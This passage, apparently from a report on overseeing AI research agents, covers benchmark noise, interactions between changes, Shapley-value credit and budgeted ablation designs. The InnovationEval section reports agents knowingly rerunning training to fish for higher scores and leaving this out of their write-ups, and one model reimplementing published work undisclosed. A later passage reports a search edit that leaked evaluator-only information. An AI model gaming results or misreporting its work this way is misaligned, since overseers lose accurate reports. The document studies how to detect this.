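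The overseer also has to rescore the old model after a benchmark is corrected, before comparing it with a new one. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a popular coding benchmark, are broken. Repairing them would improve the benchmark, but it could also change the old model's score.

### Claims and results in InnovationEval

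Agents may also exploit noise knowingly. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports early results from InnovationEval, a test by the research organisation Epoch AI of whether agents can invent a machine-learning method as good as one that people recently published and the agents have never seen. The human method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each received 3,000 GPU-hours, a strong baseline to beat, and no internet access.

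Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous assessment. But it slowed training considerably, and the part that followed the rules achieved only 15% at similar training times. Even that gain seems to have come from copying methods Sol already had access to. Fable 5's method did not improve performance at all.

The agents' own reports made their work look much better. Both agents had repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would eventually produce a higher score, and their transcripts show they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing and only for some metrics, while Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also described the agents' mechanisms in detail, although the mechanisms did little, and barely acknowledged the existing work they were based on.

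Newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training did not fully match it either. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly reimplementing SDPO, without saying so in its submission. These results come from a single research problem, and Owen and Bye stress that models have been improving very quickly, so the 15% may soon be out of date.

To guard against reruns, an overseer can group the runs in the log whose code is nearly identical and treat each group as repeated measurements of one method. The best of ten identical runs will score about 1.5 standard deviations above the method's true level, so the average of the ten is a much better estimate of what the method achieves.

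## Interactions between changes and the rules for dividing credit

After repeated runs have confirmed a jump, the overseer still has to work out which of the kept changes produced it. All sensible methods of measuring each change's contribution give the same answer unless the changes interact. In that case the methods disagree, sometimes about whether a change contributed anything.

### Measuring an interaction

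Let v(S) be the gain over the baseline when a system contains the set of changes S. For example, v(AB) is the gain with changes A and B both installed, and the baseline's own gain is zero. The two-way interaction between A and B is

I(A, B) = v(AB) − v(A) − v(B)

A positive interaction is a *synergy*, because the changes achieve more together than their separate gains add up to. A negative interaction can mean that the changes are *redundant*: they repair the same fault, so the second adds nothing once the first is in place. It can also mean that one change harms the other's result. If A alone saves four minutes of training and C alone saves three, but both together save only two, the interaction is −5 and adding C makes A's result worse. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026), which studies how pieces of information from different phases of a robot's task combine, also treats a negative interaction as a sign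 of either redundancy or suppression. Researchers should therefore report the interaction next to the gains used to calculate it.

If a set S of other changes is already present when A and B are added, the interaction of A and B is v(S, A, B) − v(S, A) − v(S, B) + v(S). The three-way interaction of A, B and C is the amount by which the interaction of A and B changes when C is added.

### Sums and ratios

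Whether two changes interact can depend on whether one compares sums or ratios. Epidemiologists have studied this problem for decades because they need to know whether two exposures together are worse than each one separately. The table gives three cases from *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014). The first two are invented, and the third is the measured risk of lung cancer, with smoking as factor A and asbestos as factor B. On the ratio scale, the interaction is the joint risk ratio divided by the product of the two separate risk ratios, so a value of 1 means no interaction.

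| Case | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Interaction (sums) | Interaction (ratios) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, no interaction in sums | 2% | 7% | 5% | 10% | 0 | 0.57 |
| Invented, no interaction in ratios | 2% | 4% | 5% | 10% | +3 points | 1 |
| Lung cancer | 0.11% | 0.95% | 0.67% | 4.50% | +2.99 points | 0.78 |

For lung cancer, the interaction is positive on the additive scale and negative on the multiplicative scale. VanderWeele and Knol add that if both factors have any effect, they must interact on at least one of the two scales. Saying that two changes "interact" without naming a scale therefore means little more than that both have an effect.

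Whether two changes to an AI system interact can depend on whether their effects are measured in percentage points or as ratios. Suppose an agent's task has two independent steps, each of which succeeds half the time, so the agent completes 25% of tasks. One change raises the first step's success rate to 80%, and another does the same for the second. Either change alone raises completion to 40%, and both together raise it to 64%. The combined gain is 9 percentage points more than the sum of the separate gains, even though neither change affects how well the other works. Measured as ratios, the effects don't interact, because each change multiplies the completion rate by 1.6 with or without the other. VanderWeele and Knol describe a similar case, a disease with two independent stages, and warn against inferring a physical mechanism from a statistical interaction.

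Benchmark scores cause a further problem because they cannot exceed 100%. If a model starts at 50% and two changes each triple its odds of a correct answer, either change alone raises the score to 75% and both together raise it to 90%. The changes look partly redundant in percentage points but don't interact in odds. *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect*, a psychology paper, discusses such "removable" interactions on scales that run from zero to one.

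The right scale depends on the question. Sums are suited to measuring how many GPU-hours the changes saved. Ratios are more natural for speed-ups, since a change that halves training time often halves whatever time remains after other changes. VanderWeele and Knol recommend reporting both.

Some interactions remain under any rescaling that keeps the scores in the same order. This happens when a change helps in one setting but hurts, or does nothing, in another. *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests* gives the example of a gene that increases a trait in one environment and decreases it in another, where no such rescaling can give both effects the same sign.

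### One run and four divisions of credit

The following invented example shows how much the choice of method matters. An agent makes three changes to a language model and its tools. Change A lengthens the context window (the amount of text the model can read at once), B adds long documents to the training data, and C adds a step that summarises texts too long for the window. An overseer later tests every combination on a benchmark and finds these gains over the baseline, in points:

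| Changes installed | A | B | C | AB | AC | BC | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | 4 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 4 | 3 | 10 |

The long documents are useless until the window is long enough to hold them, so A and B have an interaction of +6. The longer window makes the summaries unnecessary, so A and C have an interaction of −3. B and C don't interact, and the three-way interaction is also zero. Changing the scale would not remove the A–B or A–C interaction, because B helps only when A is present, and C helps only when A is absent.

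The agent made the changes in the order C, A, B. In the log, C therefore gets credit for 3 points, A for 1 (from 3 to 4) and B for 6 (from 4 to 10). *Add-one-in* adds each change alone to the baseline and gives A 4, B 0 and C 3, a total of only 7. *Leave-one-out* removes each change alone from the finished system and gives A 7, B 6 and C 0, a total of 13.

The *Shapley value* is a change's average added gain over every order in which the agent could have made the changes. Three changes have six possible orders:

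| Order | Added by A | Added by B | Added by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 7 | 0 | 3 |
| C, A, B (the actual order) | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| C, B, A | 7 | 0 | 3 |
| Average | 5.5 | 3 | 1.5 |

The Shapley values add up to 10, the true total. Each row also adds up to 10, because the steps in any order lead from the baseline to the finished system.

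All four methods start from the same separate gains (4 for A, 0 for B and 3 for C) and differ only in how they treat the interactions. Add-one-in leaves them out. Leave-one-out counts each interaction in full for both changes involved, so A gets 4 + 6 − 3 = 7. Credit by log order assigns each interaction to whichever change came later, so B gets all 6 points of its synergy with A. The Shapley value splits each interaction equally between the two changes, so A gets 4 + 3 − 1.5 = 5.5.

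Each method suits a different practical question:

| Method | A | B | C | Total | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log order | 1 | 6 | 3 | 10 | When did the score rise during the run? |
| Add-one-in | 4 | 0 | 3 | 7 | Which changes would have helped on their own? |
| Leave-one-out | 7 | 6 | 0 | 13 | Which single change can be removed from the finished system? |
| Shapley | 5.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 10 | How should a total be shared out? |

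Using a method for the wrong question can lead to bad decisions. Someone with a different baseline who wanted to borrow one change might choose B because it produced the largest step in the log, even though B alone does nothing on the baseline used here. An engineer simplifying the finished system can safely remove C, but C's value of zero applies only while A stays in the system.

Leave-one-out is especially misleading when several changes do the same job. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes three agents that all give the same perfect answer, worth 14 points. Removing any one of them doesn't change the score, so leave-one-out gives all three zero credit. Removing every agent with zero credit would then leave no answer. The Shapley value gives each agent a third of the 14 points.

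### The rules behind the Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley introduced the value in 1953 for games in which players cooperate and then share the winnings. Here the changes are the players and the benchmark gain is the winnings. The credit for change *i* is

φ(i) = Σ [(s − 1)! × (n − s)! / n!] × [v(S) − v(S without i)]

where the sum covers every set S that contains *i*, *s* is the number of changes in S, and *n* is the number of changes in total. The factorials count the orders in which *i* arrives just after the rest of S. With three changes, the weight is 1/3 for sets of one or three changes and 1/6 for sets of two. For A this gives 4/3 + 10/6 + 1/6 + 7/3 = 5.5, as in the table of orders.

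People usually justify the formula by four conditions, or axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the credits add up to the total gain.
- **Symmetry:** two changes that add the same amount to every set of other changes get equal credit.
- **Dummy:** a change that never adds anything gets no credit.
- **Additivity:** if the metric is the sum of two tests, a change's credit is the sum of its credits on each test.

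The Shapley value is the only formula that meets all the axioms, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value*, which combines efficiency and the dummy condition into one axiom. Add-one-in and leave-one-out fail efficiency. Assigning credit by log order fails symmetry, because when two changes repair the same fault, the earlier one gets all the credit.

Researchers already apply the formula to similar problems. *Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025) divides credit among an agent's modules, such as planning and reflection, by replacing default modules with test versions in every combination. *HyperSHAP* (2025) does the same for training settings. It contrasts this with an older form of ablation that changes settings one at a time in a single order. Results from a single order, like those in a research log, are not enough to separate a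 setting's own effect from its interactions with settings changed earlier.

### The methods compared on a real agent

Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested all 32 combinations of five components in an agent based on Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model from 2024. The components were tool use and written instructions for planning, memory, step-by-step reasoning and reflection. The agent answered questions that require facts from several documents, and was scored from 0 to 1 on how well its answers overlapped with the correct ones. It scored 0.047 without any of the components and 0.210 with all five, a gain of 0.163. The first two columns below are derived from Liu's scores for the combinations, and the third gives Liu's Shapley values.

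| Component | Add-one-in | Leave-one-out | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | +0.237 | +0.183 | +0.177 |
| Reasoning | +0.052 | +0.068 | +0.028 |
| Reflection | +0.003 | 0.000 | +0.004 |
| Memory | +0.028 | −0.044 | −0.016 |
| Planning | −0.037 | −0.003 | −0.029 |
| Total | +0.283 | +0.204 | +0.164 |

Tool use gets far more credit than the other changes under every method. Some of its lead is an artefact, because the instructions for tool use also contained the command for submitting an answer. Memory appears to help the bare agent and harm the full one, but this change of sign may be noise. The scores come from one random seed, and when Liu repeated some of the combinations with ten seeds, the standard deviations were about 0.03 to 0.05.

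The largest interaction is among tool use, reasoning and reflection. With tool use in place, adding reasoning alone lowered the score from 0.284 to 0.217, and adding reflection alone lowered it to 0.212, but adding both gave 0.271. The interaction between reasoning and reflection is therefore +0.126 with tool use. Without tool use, it is −0.048. The three-way interaction is the difference between these two values, which Liu reports as +0.175, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.004 to 0.352. The evidence for it is weak. Over ten seeds, the interaction between reasoning and reflection with tool use in place falls from 0.126 to 0.045.

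Interactions may also matter less than the individual effects. A model that adds a fixed amount for each component explains about 92% of the variation among Liu's 32 scores, and including all the two-way interactions made predictions worse. Most of that fit probably comes from tool use, since every combination with it outscored every combination without it. Still, an overseer may find that one change explains most of a jump and that the interactions among the rest are too small to measure.

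### Reporting joint effects separately

Shapley values don't show interactions separately because they divide them among the changes involved. A change with B's 3 points might always add 3, or it might add nothing without A. *Interaction indices* keep joint effects separate. The *Shapley interaction index* of two changes is their interaction averaged over the sets of other changes that might already be present, with weights similar to those in the Shapley formula. For A and B, the interaction is +6 whether or not C is present, so the index is +6. The index is −3 for A and C, and 0 for B and C.

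*An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players* (Roubens and Grabisch, 1999) derived this index from versions of the linearity, dummy and symmetry axioms and a rule that links larger sets to smaller ones. It did not require efficiency, which *Faith-Shap* (2022) lists as a gap. This matters in the example because the Shapley values add up to 10 and the interaction indices to 3, so a report that added them together would give a gain of 13. The extra 3 points come from counting the interactions twice, since the Shapley values already include them.

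*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) restores efficiency. When the analysis stops at pairs, its index gives each change only its gain over the baseline and assigns everything else to the pairs:

A 4 + B 0 + C 3 + AB 6 − AC 3 + BC 0 = 10

This is the most useful summary of the example because it has the correct total and shows that A and B work together. It is simple here because the three-way interaction is zero. If all three changes together had gained 12 points instead of 10, the index would have divided the extra 2 points equally among the three pairs, even though no pair produces them alone. An overseer who finds a large three-way interaction should therefore report it as a three-way interaction. All of these figures require testing many combinations of changes, and the next section covers the resources this takes.

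### Whether credit can be divided at all

The main objection to the Shapley value is that a fair division of credit doesn't establish what caused the gain. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described the value as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, calls it an evaluation of a player's prospects before the game. But an overseer is looking back at a single run, in which the agent chose its changes deliberately. In the example, A adds 4, 10, 1 or 7 points depending on what is already installed, and never its Shapley value of 5.5.

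The average also includes orders that the agent would never have followed. A loop that keeps only changes that raise the score would drop B whenever it came before A, and C whenever it came after A. Of the six orders, only the actual one (C, A, B) keeps all three changes.

Critics make similar objections to using Shapley values to explain which inputs a model relied on. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) argues that dividing a payout is a poor match for what people want from an explanation, and advises against using the values this way except in narrow settings where the result has a clear meaning. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) finds that the values can give credit to irrelevant inputs and none to relevant ones. It suggests this happens partly because the average includes sets of inputs that should not count.

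The objection is weaker for changes to code than for inputs to a model. Removing an input means deciding what to put in its place, but an engineer can usually remove a change by reverting it and retraining. Each of the seven gains in the example is a causal fact that someone can measure by experiment, even if the agent would never have tried that combination of changes, so only the averaging is a convention.

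The overseer can leave out a combination that cannot run. *Interaction indices for games on combinatorial structures with forbidden coalitions* (2011) extends interaction to such cases. For example, if B's code needed A's, only the three orders with A before B would remain, and the average credits would be 3 for A, 6 for B and 1 for C. But excluding every order that the agent would not have followed goes too far, because only the order C, A, B would remain, which gives the same credits as the log.

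Even when every combination can run, the credits have a practical weakness because they depend on where one change ends and the next begins. If the agent had made A in two commits, each useless without the other, the two halves would together get 6 points instead of 5.5, B would get 2 instead of 3, and C would get 2 instead of 1.5, even though the finished system would be identical. An agent or employee rewarded by Shapley value would therefore have a reason to split work into smaller changes.

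The Shapley value is therefore reasonable when people have to share out a fixed sum, such as prize money, and have agreed in advance on what counts as one change. It is a poor way to explain what caused a jump in capability, so for that purpose the overseer should report the measured gains and interactions instead.

### When to name a set of changes

VanderWeele and Knol divide a joint effect into the parts due to each factor alone and the part due to their interaction. In a lung cancer study, they attribute 0.8% of the joint effect of smoking and a genetic variant to the variant alone, 51.4% to smoking alone and 47.8% to the interaction. Dividing the 10-point gain of A and B in the same way gives 40% to A alone, nothing to B alone and 60% to the interaction. No experiment can show how to divide that 60% between A and B, because it appears only when both are installed.

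An overseer should name a set of changes as jointly responsible when a large part of the gain appears only with all of them present, that part is clearly larger than the noise, and the interaction exists on the scale that matters for the decision. Measuring an interaction as precisely as a simple difference takes about twice as many runs of each version, because an interaction combines four scores instead of two.

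Redundant changes need different wording because they are alternatives to each other. In the example, one could fairly report that A and B together produced the 10-point gain, that A alone gives 4 points and B alone gives none, and that C gives 3 points without A but adds none when A is present.

Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Automating the Design of Embodied Agent Architectures*, used automated searches to redesign an agent that navigates buildings, then tested each edit the searches kept by adding it alone to the original agent. One search kept three edits, which together raised the success rate by 6.6 points on tasks the search had not used. Added alone, an edit that made the agent tolerate small errors in elevation raised the rate by 5.2 points, while new decision rules lowered it by 0.2 and tags on the agent's history lowered it by 3.6. The separate effects add up to only 1.4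 points, so interactions between the edits would have to account for the other 5.2.

This apparently strong synergy rests on only three test passes per version. If the passes were independent, the standard error of the 5.2 is about 2.8 points, too large to support a claim of joint responsibility. Most of the gain can be credited to the elevation edit alone. Zhou and colleagues tested the history tags only on the original agent, so the tags' effect on the finished agent is still unknown. An engineer deciding whether to delete them would need a leave-one-out test.

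A different search found its own version of the elevation edit and kept one other edit with it. The elevation edit alone gained 5.7 points, the other edit alone gained 0.3, and the two together gained 5.6. Because there is so little sign of an interaction, an overseer can simply credit the elevation edit.

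## Choosing which ablations to run on a limited budget

A run with 20 kept changes has 1,048,576 possible versions, since each change can be in or out. At five minutes each, training them all on one machine would take about ten years. An overseer can afford perhaps a hundred or so, and a sensible order of work is:

1. Locate the jump.
2. Group changes that belong together.
3. Screen the groups for the ones that matter.
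4. Test the interactions that look likely.
5. Verify the answer on fresh runs.

Suppose an agent kept 20 changes to a language model while watching only its training loss. The overseer later runs a long-document benchmark and finds that the score has risen from 40 to 52 points. Scores for the same version vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 1 point. The overseer doesn't know that 9 of the 12 points come from combining change 6, a longer context window, with change 14, long documents in the training data. Neither change helps without the other. The remaining 18 changes add 3 points in total.

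### Locating the jump

Bisection takes the fewest tests to find where in a sequence of changes a jump in score occurred. The overseer tests the version in the middle. If it has the high score, the jump happened in the first half; otherwise, it happened in the second. Each test halves the number of candidates, so 1,024 commits need about 10 tests and 20 changes need at most five. Git has a built-in command for this, which programmers mostly use to find the commit that broke something.

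In the invented run, bisection identifies change 14. This answer is correct but incomplete, because bisection tests only logged versions, and every logged version with the long documents also has the longer window. Bisection therefore finds whichever change completed the combination, and it would have identified the window if the agent had made the two changes in the opposite order. One extra run, adding only change 14 to the baseline, would show that change 14 isn't enough on its own.

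Bisection also needs a single, clear jump in the score. If the score rises gradually over many changes, there is no single jump to find, and if one test is misleading, the search continues in the wrong half and never returns. Here the overseer can use 46 points as the cutoff. Every version's score is at least three standard deviations from it, so one run per test is enough. A jump of 2 points would need many runs per test.

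Zeller (1999), in *Yesterday, my program worked. Today, it does not. Why?*, introduced *delta debugging* for cases where linear or binary search fails, including those where several changes cause a failure together. It can test any subset of the changes, including versions that never existed:

1. Split the changes into two halves and add each half to the baseline.
2. If one half produces the jump by itself, continue with that half.
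3. If neither does, part of the cause lies in each. Search the first half with the whole second half installed, then the second half with the whole first half installed, and combine the results.

In the invented run, the window is in the first half and the documents are in the second, so neither half produces the jump alone. With changes 11–20 installed, four tests narrow the first half down to change 6. With changes 1–10 installed, six tests narrow the second half down to change 14. Including the two initial tests of the halves, finding both changes takes 12 tests, compared with at most five to find one of them.

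Zeller tried the method on GDB, a debugger, after a new release broke something that used to work. The two releases differed by 178,000 lines, and his prototype traced the failure to a single change within a few hours. AI training is harder because each test is a training run with a noisy score. The method also assumes that adding more changes never undoes the jump, which is false if one of them is harmful. If two different sets of changes would each produce the jump, the method may find only one. It works best for a sudden jump with few causes, so the overseer needs another approach for the remaining 3 points.

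### Grouping changes

Some combinations of edits don't form working code, so the overseer should group edits that depend on each other. Grouping suspected substitutes is just as useful, since only removing all of them at once shows how much they contribute together. Edits to the same function and edits that the agent justified with the same reason are good candidates for grouping.

Removing changes as a group can also hide their individual effects. If one change adds 2 points and another takes 2 away, removing both makes no difference. The overseer should therefore split any group whose removal affects the score, and also any group whose removal doesn't but whose members might have opposite effects.

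With few enough groups, it is practical to run a *full factorial* design, which tests every combination of groups. Five groups of four changes have 32 combinations. Each group is present in 16 of them and absent from the other 16, so comparing the two sets gives a precise estimate of the group's effect. The design also measures every interaction between groups, but not interactions between changes in the same group.

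In the invented run, two of the 18 remaining changes work only as a pair, and three others look like substitutes for one another. Treating each group as one unit leaves 15 units to screen.

### Screening many changes at once

A *screening design* includes about half of the changes in each run, in a balanced pattern. The best-known pattern, which the statisticians Robin Plackett and J. P. Burman published in 1946, can test up to 23 changes in 24 runs. Each change is present in 12 of the runs, and any two changes appear together in six. A change's measured effect is the average score of the runs with it minus the average of the runs without it.

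The screen is efficient because every run provides information about every change. If σ is the standard deviation between runs, each estimated effect has a standard error of 0.41σ, compared with 1.41σ for leave-one-out with a single run per version. Matching the screen's precision with leave-one-out would take 12 runs of each of the 21 versions, or 252 in total.

The drawback is *aliasing*, where the design cannot separate one effect from another. In the previous section's example, A lengthened the context window, B added long documents, and C added a summarising step. Suppose an overseer tests only four of the eight versions: A alone, B alone, C alone, and all three together. The gains are 4, 0, 3 and 10 points. C's effect appears to be the average of 3 and 10 minus the average of 4 and 0, or 4.5 points. Its true average effect is 1.5. The other 3 points are half of the interaction between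 A and B, because in these four runs C is present exactly when A and B are both present or both absent.

Aliasing is weaker in the 24-run design, where an interaction between two changes can shift the measured effect of a third by at most a sixth of the interaction's size. But the 9-point interaction between the window and the documents could still shift an unrelated effect by 1.5 points, half of what the other 18 changes add in total. The overseer already knows about this pair and can leave both changes installed in every run. To guard against unknown interactions, they can add 24 mirror-image runs, each installing the changes that the original run left out and removing the ones it included. With all 48 runs, two-way interactions no longer distort the measured effects of individual changes, though the overseer usually still can't tell which changes interact.

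Another option is to sample Shapley orders. The overseer picks a random order, installs the changes one at a time, and records how much each adds. For 20 changes, each order requires 19 new versions between the baseline and the finished system, so ten orders take 192 runs, including one each for the baseline and the finished system.

If no interaction involves more than two changes, adding the changes in one order and then in reverse is enough to find their Shapley values. In the order C, A, B, change A adds 1 point, and in the reverse order it adds 10. The average, 5.5, is exactly A's Shapley value, because credit for each interaction goes to one of its two changes in the first order and to the other in the reverse. This takes 40 runs for 20 changes. The mirrored screen is usually the better choice, because it estimates the same values with 48 runs and less than a third of the standard error.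 With orders, however, the credits always add up to the measured total.

The table compares the designs for 20 separate changes, with one run per version.

| Design | Runs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Bisection | 5 at most | Finds only the change that completes a combination |
| Leave-one-out | 21 | Substitutes all look useless |
| Plackett–Burman screen | 24 | Interactions distort the effects of other changes |
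| All combinations of five groups | 32 | Interactions within a group stay hidden |
| One order and its reverse | 40 | Noisy, and wrong if three or more changes interact |
| Screen with its mirror image | 48 | Rarely identifies which changes interact |
| Ten random orders | 192 | Credits still vary with the choice of orders |
| All pairs | 211 | Misses interactions among three or more changes |
| Full factorial | 1,048,576 | Cost |

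Testing every pair takes 190 runs for the pairs, 20 for the single changes and one for the baseline. At about $43 per nanochat training run, the 24-run screen would cost roughly $1,000, testing every pair $9,000, and the full factorial $45 million.

Every run of a screen leaves out about half of the changes, so some versions may fail to train. A change that prevents crashes in the finished model might also look useless if these partial versions never crash.

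### Testing a suspected interaction

To test whether two changes interact, the overseer trains four versions: neither change, each one alone, and both. If the average scores are y₀, y_A, y_B and y_AB, then

average effect of A = ½ × [(y_A − y₀) + (y_AB − y_B)]

interaction = y_AB − y_A − y_B + y₀

Both formulas use all four scores, but only the one for the average effect divides by two. If each score has a standard error of *s*, the average effect also has a standard error of *s*, while the interaction has a standard error of 2*s*. Measuring the interaction as precisely as the average effect therefore takes four times as many runs. If the interaction is also half as large as the average effect, detecting it as reliably takes 16 times as many.

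Large interactions take few runs to confirm. For the 9-point interaction in the invented run, two runs of each of the four versions are plenty, or eight in total. An interaction of 2 points needs about eight runs of each version, or 32. An overseer with a limited budget can run only a few tests of that size, so they have to choose carefully which pairs of changes to test.

Running both leave-one-out and add-one-in is one way to find changes that may interact, and it takes 42 versions for 20 changes. If a change is worth more in the finished system than on the baseline, it works better with the others. In the example with A, B and C, the value in the finished system minus the value on the baseline is +3, +6 and −3, so each change interacts with at least one other. This check misses a change whose positive and negative interactions cancel out, and the results are noisy if each version is run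 only once. Reading the code can also turn up candidates, such as two edits that affect the same computation.

### Retuning after a removal

Removing a change can make a model worse both because the change itself helped and because later changes were tuned to it. Suppose an agent widened a network and then lowered the learning rate to suit it. If the overseer restores only the old width, the narrow network trains with a learning rate chosen for the wide one. Part of the drop in performance comes from the missing width and part from the unsuitable learning rate.

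Removing a change and leaving everything else alone measures how much the finished system would lose without it. Removing the change and then retuning the settings measures how much better the best system with the change is than the best one without it. The second figure is more relevant to whether the idea was necessary. It is normally smaller, because the overseer can keep the old settings if no others work better. The difference between the two figures is the part of the change's value that depended on the settings around it.

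Retuning is expensive. If each removal is tried with ten combinations of settings, 20 ablations become 200 training runs, which cost nearly $9,000 for nanochat. The finished system should get the same amount of tuning, or the comparison will favour the versions with a change removed. The winning settings then need fresh runs, like any other selected result.

The overseer can avoid most of the retuning by first removing each change in turn without retuning. Retuning can only reduce the performance drop from a removal, so a change whose removal does no harm needs no further work. Retuning is worthwhile only when the drop is large and the change plausibly depends on the settings, as network width and batch size do.

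### Verifying the answer

The last step is to remove all the changes that looked useless, in a single ablation, and retrain the stripped system with new seeds. Several losses can each be too small to notice but add up to a large one, and if some changes substitute for each other and nobody grouped them, the loss will appear only when all of them are gone. In the invented run, 16 runs each of the full and stripped systems would be enough to detect a difference of about 1 point. The whole procedure would then take 132 runs: 12 to locate the pair, 8 to confirm it, 48 for the mirrored screen, 32 for one further interaction, and 32 for this final check.

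In *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy*, an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 tuned a script that trains a small neural network to steer a spacecraft to a meeting point. The baseline network missed by 4.04 metres on average. After 57 experiments, the best configuration missed by 0.101 metres, averaged over ten seeds.

The framework then reset each of the agent's nine edits to its default value, one at a time and without retuning. It compared the resulting loss with σ, the standard deviation of the baseline's score between seeds, which was 0.26 metres:

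- If the first run is worse by at least σ, keep the edit.
- Otherwise, do a second run and average the two. If the average differs from the full system's by less than 0.5σ, drop the edit.
- If removing the edit helps by more than that, drop it and flag a possible interaction.
- If removing it costs between 0.5σ and σ, keep it as a borderline case.

Removing any one of five edits made the system clearly worse. These edits set the number of demonstrations, the length of training, the learning rate, and the network's width and depth. The other four changed the batch size, weight decay, gradient clipping and activation function, and each seemed to have no effect. But when the framework removed all four together, the average miss rose from 0.101 to 0.192 metres, so it kept all nine edits.

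The paper concludes that the four edits matter only in combination. The evidence for a loss when all four are removed is convincing, but the evidence that each edit is useless alone is weak. The threshold of 0.5σ is 0.13 metres, which is more than the finished system's entire error, so an edit could halve the error and still count as having no effect. If each edit reduced the error by just 0.023 metres, the four would account for the whole loss of 0.091 metres without any interaction.

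The threshold was too coarse because σ came from the baseline, which was far less consistent than the finished system. The finished system varied by only 0.007 metres between seeds. The joint loss was 13 times that, but still below the rule's threshold for a single edit. An overseer who removes changes from a finished system should measure the noise on that system.

The noise estimate also mattered in a second task, docking without entering a forbidden zone. The learning rate edit seemed necessary at first, but no longer did once the researchers had measured the noise over ten seeds. That left only the edits to the number of demonstrations and the length of training, and a version with just those two still met the target.

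### When one edit does most of the work

As described earlier, Zhou and colleagues used the cheaper add-one-in test and found that a single edit supplied nearly all of the gain in two of their searches. The same test can identify a harmful edit. A search on another navigation agent, SmartWay, kept two edits that together raised the success rate by 4 points on the tasks used in the search but lowered it by 9 on new ones. Added alone, an edit that made the agent vote among three sampled answers lowered the success rate on the new tasks by 7.0 points, while a check on whether the agent had arrived raised it by 1.0. The separate effects add up to −6 points instead of −9, but the 3-point difference is about one standard error, so it isn't evidence of an interaction. The obvious next step would be to remove the vote and retest the agent.

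Other gains have no main cause. In a third agent, which explores buildings to answer questions about them, the four edits changed the score by 2.0, 1.7, 0.7 and −0.6 points separately and by 3.3 points together. With only three passes each, no single edit clearly stands out.

An ablation also can't show whether a gain is legitimate. One search improved SmartWay by 9 points with an edit that gave the agent its true distance from the goal, which the evaluator knows but a real robot would not. Removing the edit would probably lower the score a lot, and it would be correct to credit the edit with the gain. Discovering that the edit was cheating would require inspecting the code or the agent's behaviour.

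### How well AI can plan and run ablations

The agents in Zhou and colleagues' searches could read detailed logs of every attempt, but they mostly relied on total scores and did not work out which of their edits had helped. Other researchers have tested AI systems specifically on ablation.

*AblationBench* (Abramovich and Chechik, 2026) has two tests. In the first, a model reads the method section of a published paper and proposes five ablations, which the benchmark compares with the ablations in the full paper. In the second, the model has to find ablations that reviewers said were missing. The best system found an average of 38% of the target ablations across both tests in the earlier version of the paper, and 45% in the later conference version.

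Ten PhD students also tried the first test on one paper each. They found 77% of the published ablations, and 62% of their proposals matched one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet found 63% on the same papers, but only 36% of its proposals matched. The models often suggested varying a setting when they should have isolated a main component, and they filled their quota of proposals without ranking them. Unranked proposals would be a serious problem for an overseer who can do only five runs.

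These results probably understate what AI can do now, since the models in the February version date from 2024 and 2025. The scoring also counts a good ablation as a mistake if it isn't in the paper.

Running ablations may be easier than choosing them. *AblateCell* (Xia, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reproduces a published model's results, then removes the model's components in separate copies of the code. In tests on three models that predict how cells respond to genetic changes, the agent completed 88.9% of the work without help, compared with 59.0% for human experts who had two hours per task and five attempts to fix each experiment.

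AblateCell chooses its next ablation with a *bandit algorithm*, which favours kinds of ablation that have had large effects so far but gives a bonus to those it has rarely tried. The reward for each ablation is the size of the change in performance, in either direction, minus a penalty for computing time. AblateCell identified 93.3% of the five most important components in each model, equivalent to 14 out of 15. A version that chose ablations at random found 53.3%, and a simple rule-based method found 40%.

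This is good evidence that an agent can spend a small budget well, but the test was easier than an overseer's task. The agent could consult a database of papers and code on such models, and without it accuracy fell to 70%. An overseer with a new research log would have no papers about the changes in it. Xia and colleagues also defined importance as the effect of removing one component, so the results don't show whether the agent can find changes that substitute for each other or work only together.

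*ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) made ablation part of a fully automated research system. One agent plans the ablations for a new method, another runs them, and a critic decides whether each component's contribution is clear. If it isn't, the system revises the method, often by removing components, and keeps the revision only if the results are better. Under that rule, the system would reject a simpler version that performs equally well, unless that version scored higher by chance.

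Nine human reviewers rated the ablations in 33 of the system's papers at 4.3 out of 5 on average, and slightly preferred them to those in human papers. Nam and colleagues did not check the ablations against known answers in their main evaluation, so the ratings show that the ablations look thorough but not that they identify the right components. A direct test would plant changes with known effects, including a few that work only when combined, and check whether the system finds them.

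AI can also help by predicting the results of experiments in advance. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, collected 2,653 experiments on nine AI systems, which had taken about 172,000 GPU-hours. They asked Claude Opus 5 to predict how much each unseen change would help. On five of the systems, the average correlation between the predicted and actual rankings was 0.51. It rose to 0.77 when the model could read records of earlier experiments on the same system. When the model chose three changes out of 16, access to the records reduced the gain it missed by 58% on average. The records also helped more than extra reasoning did, which is another reason to keep failed trials in the log.

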